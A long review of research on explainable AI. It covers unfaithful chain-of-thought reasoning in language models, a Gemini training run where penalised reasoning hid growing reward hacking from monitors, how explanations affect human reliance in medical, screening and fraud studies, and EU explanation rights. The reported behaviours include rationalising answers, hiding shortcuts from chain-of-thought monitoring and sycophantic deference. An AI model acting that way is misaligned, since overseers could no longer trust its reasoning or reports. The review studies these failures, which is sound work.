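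Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering no and produced arguments to fit.

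Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and the less accurate answers had to err in the same direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
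| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents just two pairs. It rose slightly when the model could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024. With the lower limit, the model had declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but with the higher limit it invented reasons to answer yes or no.

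Reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts, with no rationalisation involved. Arcuschin and colleagues concede this but think it unlikely to fully explain the model's lean towards one answer, partly because the model's activations already contained some information about that lean before the reasoning began.

The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, a stable lean towards yes or no on simple factual comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues found another kind on hard mathematics problems, where models sometimes used an illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented that step as proof. When asked about the step in a separate conversation, the same model classified it as illogical.

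Omissions are harder to catch than contradictions. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their CHIVE system on a reasoning model, they found cases where its reasoning left out an important part of the decision but contained no false cause. A reader could not have predicted the model's action from that reasoning.

### Do self-explanations help to predict behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, rather than searching for failures. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate.

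They gave 18 models short descriptions based on real data, such as a male patient in his forties with a certain type of chest pain and normal blood pressure. The model decided whether he had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, then saw a description that differed in at most two features and had to guess the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The experiment used five predictors and 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, which also covered subjects such as income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The measure is

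gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it. The explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. A gain of 100% is impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues put the maximum gain at 78%, and the model's explanations achieved 36%.

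Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, although the same principle would have had it go straight on again. A reader who knew only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

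Most of the misleading explanations do not look like concealed bias, though these cases do. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use relevant features.

They also looked for privileged access, which the CHIVE experiments did not find. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain in every family, but only slightly, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1.7 for Gemma 3. For GPT-5, explanations from other families' models still produced a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for its own, so nearly nine tenths of the benefit required no self-knowledge.

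### Models misjudge their own thresholds

In an earlier study from the same group, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. The datasets were small enough to run each model on every possible input, such as the 1,920 combinations of age and education in the income dataset, so the researchers knew exactly where each model's answer changed.

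When asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. For example, OpenAI's o3 was asked to change descriptions of houses so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all datasets, the models found the exact minimum only 15% of the time.

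In the loan example, Ben needed $25,000 in savings. The unrestricted answers are like telling him that $2 million would have been enough, which is true but useless. Many of the minimal answers are false, like telling him that $1,000 would have been enough, which could lead to a second refusal. Random variation does not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of the changes that had failed still failed under every wording.

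This is compatible with the positive 2026 result. An explanation can identify the right feature but give the wrong threshold, and still help predict what happens when that feature changes. The later study also grouped numbers such as age into broad ranges, so exact thresholds mattered less.

Larger models may be better at explaining their own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. Staying close is an easier standard than making the smallest possible change. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen3 family but saw no clear pattern among proprietary models.

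### Training models to explain themselves

Asking a model to be more faithful helps only a little. Hase and Potts tried prompts that demanded exhaustive reasoning or defined faithfulness, and the most effective one described the hint test itself. Their training method did much better. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Have a second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predict the answer to the version without it. If the prediction is wrong, the reasoning counts as unfaithful.
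3. Have the original model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning to state the cue's influence, and keep a rewrite only if the simulator now predicts correctly.
4. Train the model to make the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, then repeat.

On the sentence problems, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In the donut case, the trained model first reasoned that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered no. Training did not make the model less deferential, but it made the deference visible, which is already useful for debugging.

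To compare settings, Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms in one score:

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that always attributed its answer to the cue would score 0, because it would never identify an answer as unaffected by the cue. Training on one set of questions raised this score by 28 to 47 points on three other sets, and the score also improved for cues that were not used in training.

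The improvement hardly extended to cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking an answer as incorrect. The largest Qwen3 model's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general variations, such as swapping "most" for "least" in a question. This improved the simulator's accuracy by about two points, but on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these variations either. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to observe themselves in general.

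Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what an internal feature encodes and how much a given input token affects the output, using the results of existing interpretability tools as the correct answers. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for some success on new questions. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. But models trained this way learn to reproduce the tools' results, so they are also trained on any errors in those results.

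### The Gemini training accident

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, as one of the AuditBench models did on impossible programming tasks.

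If training penalises a model for reasoning about shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking them or by no longer writing about them, and only the second lets it keep the reward that the shortcuts bring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements of this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

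If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of the run there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any current model. Such a model could presumably learn more easily to leave something out.

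Google cites the accident as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Hase and Potts also trained on reasoning, but while Google penalised disclosure, their method rewards a model for disclosing an influence that an experiment has confirmed.

A chain of thought therefore gives a developer better evidence that a model has a fault than that it has none. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut or a user's opinion, that is a strong lead, and rerunning the model without the suspected cause will usually show whether it affected the answer. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning, so reading it would have exposed most of them. The absence of a mention is much weaker evidence that the model took no shortcut. It is weaker still if training penalised the reasoning, which a company that buys a model from someone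 else may be unable to find out. Correcting the faulty test that rewards a shortcut is the safer repair, because it removes the reason to take the shortcut. Penalising the sentence that revealed the shortcut makes the next one harder to find.

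## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

A doctor or fraud analyst who uses a model's advice has to accept or reject it case by case, usually without the time or means to run the model again on altered inputs. In most recent experiments, explanations either made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right, or made no clear difference to the quality of their decisions. A few experiments found that explanations helped, mainly when the users were specialists or the explanation was easy to check.

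An explanation is useful here if it helps people follow a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the goal as the right amount of trust. People who trust a system too much miss its errors, which is called overreliance, and people who trust it too little ignore its correct recommendations.

### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by counting how often people agree with the model when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 84 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the right answers but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions. She now agrees with the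 model in 94 cases instead of 80, but her decisions are slightly worse.

Agreement can also be a coincidence. If the officer would have refused an applicant anyway, her agreement with the model doesn't show that she relied on it. Many researchers therefore ask people for a first decision, then show them the advice and count how often they change their minds. Others compare the results with those of a group that never sees the advice.

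A deeper dispute is whether measures of reliance should account for what people could have known. Suppose the officer is right 70% of the time on her own and cannot tell which of the model's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to accept all of them, which makes her right 80% of the time. The usual measure would still count the 20 cases the model gets wrong as overreliance. In a 2023 paper on the field's conflicting experiments, Fok and Weld distinguish judging reliance by its outcome from judging it as a strategy. Judging the strategy is fairer to the officer but harder, because the researcher has to estimate what she could have known. Outcomes can be graded with only the correct answers. They are still a reasonable test of an explanation, because an explanation is meant to tell her something about the case in front of her.

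### Early tests with transparent models

Some early experiments used models simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights and others saw only its prediction. With a short formula, people who saw the weights were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the unusual features.

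Transparency can also make people too ready to overrule a model. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees of a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. The employees more readily accepted recommendations from a model they could not interpret, and they performed better with it. So making a model interpretable solves the problem of unfaithful explanations, but it isn't enough for people to learn when to trust the model.

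### Skin images: laypeople and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without help from a model that was right about 10 of them. Some saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar pictures with the predicted diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. GPT-4V's text justified the other model's prediction but didn't show how that model worked.

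On average, the model raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Shown to laypeople | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people defer to the model more. In one case the model mistook an irregular mole for melanoma, and the written explanation cited the mole's uneven shape, colour and border as evidence. These features are real warning signs of melanoma, so a layperson could hardly tell that the conclusion was wrong.

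Whether the text improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the text raised users' accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If these effects were the same for other models, the text would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. The model in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so its users were more accurate on average with the text, although the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. Average accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm about a mole.

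The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a harder task: typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, chosen from hundreds of skin diseases. Without the model, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, and the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Its wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, so Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the model's errors.

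That conclusion is stronger than the measure allows. Accuracy could not fall far from 11.5%, and a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis is no less accurate. The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only when the model was right, and the deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among the students, after adjusting for other differences. Even this label is rough, because each layperson saw only two wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the model and was wrong 30% of the time would get both of those pictures wrong in 9% of cases by chance.

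The language model's text helped the physicians least. They gained 17.7 points with the text and 25.8 with the prediction alone, though this difference may be due to chance. The text did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model. When the prediction was wrong, the text made laypeople's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

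### Screening entries for MIT Solve

A field experiment tested the same kind of persuasive text on real decisions. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 volunteers screened 48 entries to a health equity competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. This first round of screening removes entries that don't meet a minimum standard. The screeners worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

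Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale. On factual criteria, the rationale did not significantly change how often they followed the recommendation. On criteria that required judgement, screeners who saw the rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. Screeners can check a factual claim against the application, but they have no definite way to check a fluent opinion about an idea's promise.

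*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions. People given AI recommendations made better decisions than people working alone, but adding a narrative rationale to the recommendations brought no further gain. A later version of the research is more negative. In the passages quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with narratives did not. Neither version found that adding a narrative to a recommendation improved decisions.

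The later version attributes the failure to fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects bad advice. Screeners were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, including entries that an independent expert panel thought should go through. Wrongly rejecting an entry is the more serious mistake in a first round, because later judges can remove a weak entry but will never see a rejected one. However, the panel's opinion is not a certain measure of quality, and experts could also disagree about an unconventional entry.

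Lane and colleagues also found that screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale. Careful reading may have exposed errors, or screeners who already disagreed may have looked for grounds to do so. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found the same overall pattern as the Solve experiment. Narratives from a language model increased reliance on AI, even when it was wrong, but did not improve accuracy.

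### Professional fraud analysts

Volunteers judging unfamiliar cases may behave differently from people doing their own job. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues therefore worked with three professional analysts who review credit card purchases for a large online retailer (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). In an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the same analysts had been significantly more accurate with explanations. But half the purchases there were fraudulent, the analysts had to approve or decline each one, and every mistake counted equally.

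Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They measured mistakes in money. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the fraud it attracts later, and that blocking a genuine one costs $80 in present and future sales. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the total cost of mistakes divided by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought, so lower is better.

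| Shown to analysts | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and model's risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

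The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it didn't clearly save money, because they missed about as much fraud as before. None of the three explanation methods improved on the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for models built from decision trees, slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy but also the highest losses, because they blocked fewer genuine purchases and let more fraud through. The differences in losses could be due to chance, but they illustrate why counting correct decisions is a poor way to measure whether the work achieves its aim.

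The last two rows are placebos. The irrelevant features included the seconds in a purchase's time stamp and the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated the placebo information much lower than the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good with either. With the real explanations, they said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone, but they didn't perform better.

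This is the most realistic of these tests but also the smallest. Each condition had 500 purchases, of which only about 75 were fraudulent. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations, a difference of seven or eight cases. An effect of that size would matter to the retailer, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to skip explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

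### Do people read the explanations?

An explanation can't improve a decision if the person making it doesn't read the explanation. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study how the format of explanations affects trust, but changed their subject when they saw how little time participants spent on the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant made a first guess, saw a model's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice.

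In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds at this stage. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to pick the answer that contradicted the model. Only 13% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test followed it. This result somewhat overstates how often people ignore explanations, because the case was the easiest in the set and the model agreed with every participant's first choice. Participants spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their first choice as on those that didn't.

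Ignoring the explanations did not hurt participants' results. They were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after they saw the model's suggestion. Those who made the final choice in under two seconds did better (75.1%) than those who took over twenty (66.8%), presumably because they were quick on the easy cases. The model was right in 11 of its 15 suggestions, or 73%, so accepting every suggestion would have been about as accurate. Skimming was sensible for someone paid a fixed amount to finish a survey. A loan officer accountable for her decisions may read more carefully, although a heavy workload could lead her to skim too.

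### Bogus explanations

If people judge an explanation by how it sounds, one unrelated to the model might work as well as a real one. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call explanations bogus if they are plausible but not at all faithful. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants then saw the predictions of a fictitious AI, supposedly trained on the singers, countries and lyrics. The researchers chose the predictions so that half were wrong and they contradicted about half of each participant's correct guesses.

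Half the participants also received an explanation for every prediction. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to write a text that treated it as the main reason for the prediction. In one text, ChatGPT described a line of an Austrian song as showing determination and then praised the singer's delivery, which an AI that read only lyrics could not have heard.

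Fewer people in this group followed the AI's suggestions, and they were more critical of its performance, but they reported more trust in it. The drop in compliance may have little to do with the explanations, because this group had already taken longer over the songs and got 70% right, against 63% in the other group, before seeing any predictions. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, but the mismatch between reported trust and behaviour is more convincing because the fraud analysts showed a similar one. A company that tests explanations by asking customers whether they trust the system could therefore choose explanations that don't improve customers' decisions.

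### When explanations have helped

Some studies find that explanations improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists examined 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI that explained its diagnosis in dermatological terms than with one that gave only the diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians made more accurate diagnoses when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave an answer without reasons or a list of possible diagnoses.

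Other favourable results are weaker than they look. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen during surgery better when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. The anaesthetists were never shown the predictions alone, so the whole benefit may have come from the predictions. Explanations would also have seemed to help the laypeople judging skin images if Xu and colleagues had compared those laypeople only with people who had no AI.

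According to the best account, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make an AI's answer much easier to check than to work out alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking participants to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, a person can follow the line and see whether it runs through a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, where checking was much less work than solving. They made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could check the route. Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow such a quick check.

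This accounts for many of the conflicting results. A list of features that raised a purchase's risk score doesn't show whether the purchase was fraudulent, so the analyst has to read the list and still go through the data. A layperson can easily confirm an AI's statement that a mole has an irregular border, but doesn't know how much that proves. A dermatologist does, and can notice if the AI has ignored a more important sign. Similarly, the students who saw the snow behind the wolves knew it was irrelevant.

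The reader must also know something the model does not. Spillner and colleagues (2023) report that Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions, because people and the model made mistakes on the same cases. Professional experience alone may not be enough. In the MIT Solve experiment, narratives affected experts as much as volunteers, but the experiment counted any employee, sponsor or reviewer affiliated with the programme as an expert, a much looser standard than years of seeing patients.

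Format matters too, but the evidence doesn't favour one format for everyone. Fluent text from a language model had the largest effect on laypeople, in both directions, and the smallest benefit for primary care physicians. The physicians in Spitzer and colleagues' study, however, did best with written reasoning. These studies used different language models and tasks, so the difference may have little to do with the prose. A fairer test of whether prose can help people notice errors would use text that gives a reason for the prediction and a reason against it, so that readers could weigh the two.

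Having people answer before they see the model's advice may help more than improving the explanation. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants saw the advice before giving their own answer. Among physicians who received the language model's text, the rate of deference was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, so the benefit of deciding first may be limited to cases where the model is wrong. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues, designs that force people to think for themselves, such as asking for a decision before showing the advice, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked these designs less.

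## Can a person refused by a model rely on the explanation given?

A person refused a loan or a phone contract by a model can rely only partly on the explanation. It may reveal a wrong entry in their file or a change that would get them accepted. But it is poor evidence that the decision was fair, because the company that refused them usually chose the explanation.

Whoever built the tools for the doctors and fraud analysts in the previous section wanted them to decide well. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this kind of setting cooperative, and they include debugging and scientific research in the category. A loan refusal is adversarial. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to argue discrimination, so it has little to gain from giving one that exposes a weakness in its model.

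### The argument against the company's explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. An explanation helps someone to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true.
2. In an adversarial setting, the company has no incentive to give the most revealing explanation.
3. A complex model has no single correct explanation, so an outsider can't show that the company should have given a different one.
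4. The company can therefore choose, from many plausible explanations, one that suits it and is hard to contest.

The second step relies on a comparison with human experts. People come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly hold up, and the expert has a reputation to lose. Someone who applies for a loan once can't build up such a record. A regulator or consumer group could reduce this problem by comparing the explanations the bank gives to its thousands of applicants.

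Ben's refusal illustrates the third step, which follows from the mathematics of attribution described earlier. If the bank compares him with Anna, who has the same income but also some savings, her savings explain the whole gap between their scores. If it compares him with an approved applicant who also has no savings but earns $12,500 more, the difference in income explains the whole gap. Both explanations are correct, and the bank can send Ben whichever it prefers.

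The danger is often that an explanation is selective rather than false. A bank that would rather not discuss how it treats savings can truthfully explain a refusal by talking about income.

### What the experiments found

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that give a company this freedom: the explanation method, its settings, the model and the data the method compares the applicant with. They show the effect of most of these choices on small public datasets.

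To examine how the choice of method affects an explanation, researchers trained a gradient boosting model on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then explained one person's prediction in four ways, including SHAP, LIME and an attribution derived from counterfactuals generated with the program DiCE. SHAP gave a large score to age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first.

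Counterfactual explanations leave the company even more choice. In a German dataset with 20 features about borrowers, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could use this variety to find the change that is easiest for the applicant, or to avoid mentioning an embarrassing feature.

The choice of model affects the explanation even if the explanation method is fixed. On data about diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions and were about equally accurate (71% and 74%), but their SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one typical person under gradient boosting also worked under logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals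 that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none.

To examine how the comparison data affects an explanation, the researchers made up a dataset with two features and two groups of people. They explained the same person's result twice, first against that person's own group and then against everyone. Almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other, even though the model and the person had not changed.

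A useless model can produce sensible-looking explanations, which is the most worrying result for applicants. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on the real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

These experiments show that large differences occur, but not how often. The researchers compared bar charts by eye and took their main examples from the first few people in each test set. Some of the other charts look quite similar. However, the researchers mostly used the settings recommended in the software's documentation and did not try to produce a misleading result. A company that searched for a convenient explanation could presumably find a larger difference. A provider can also make a biased model look fair. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*,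 Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude from their survey of the field that post hoc methods cannot certify fairness.

The argument is strongest against feature attributions, because an applicant has no way to check them. Nothing Ben could observe would show whether "Your income contributed −0.5" is correct. By contrast, "With savings of $25,000 you would have qualified" is either true or false of the model, even if many other such statements are also true. An examiner could test it in a second, and Ben could test it by saving the money and applying again. The law could also limit the company's freedom by prescribing a method and a comparison group, although the company would still choose the model.

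### The European right to meaningful information

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22 lets them ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether these articles amounted to a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right to one and that the EU's highest court would have to settle the question.

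The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a phone contract that cost €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing.

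The explanation CK received contradicted the decision. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told her too little, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already done enough. A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

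The Court of Justice confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which closely resembles a counterfactual explanation.

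A list of top features would probably not satisfy the judgment. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A list of the top three features, such as "income, age, address", doesn't explain how the company used them, and it may leave out other data the company used. The list would come much closer to what the court suggested if the company also explained what change in each feature would have altered the result.

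It would also be more useful for an appeal. CK could do little with "equal weighting". If the agency had told her that one more year at her address would have changed the result, she could have checked the date in her file or argued that a recent move is weak evidence of whether someone can pay €10 a month.

The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough, but the judgment gives CK no direct way to verify the one she receives. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The expert's list of other people's scores would therefore have to go to an authority or a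 court before CK could see any of it. This is a sensible compromise, but she depends on an official who is able and willing to check the explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which the AI Act Service Desk sets out in *Article 86*. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

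Unlike the GDPR's right, the right in Article 86 also covers decisions that a computer did not make alone. If a bank employee signs a refusal after looking at a model's score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect because of this exception and because it covers only high-risk systems.

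The date from which Article 86 applies is not entirely clear. Formally, it applies from 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. But a few days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the first three sections of Chapter III will apply to the types of system covered by Article 86 only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not itself postponed. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

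An applicant who invoked Article 86 in December 2026 would therefore formally have the right, but the bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk yet. The bank's argument seems stronger, because another provision supports it. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that companies may sell further units of such a system as long as its design stays the same. A private bank that installs a scoring system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged might never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86. They would still have GDPR rights if the system decided alone.

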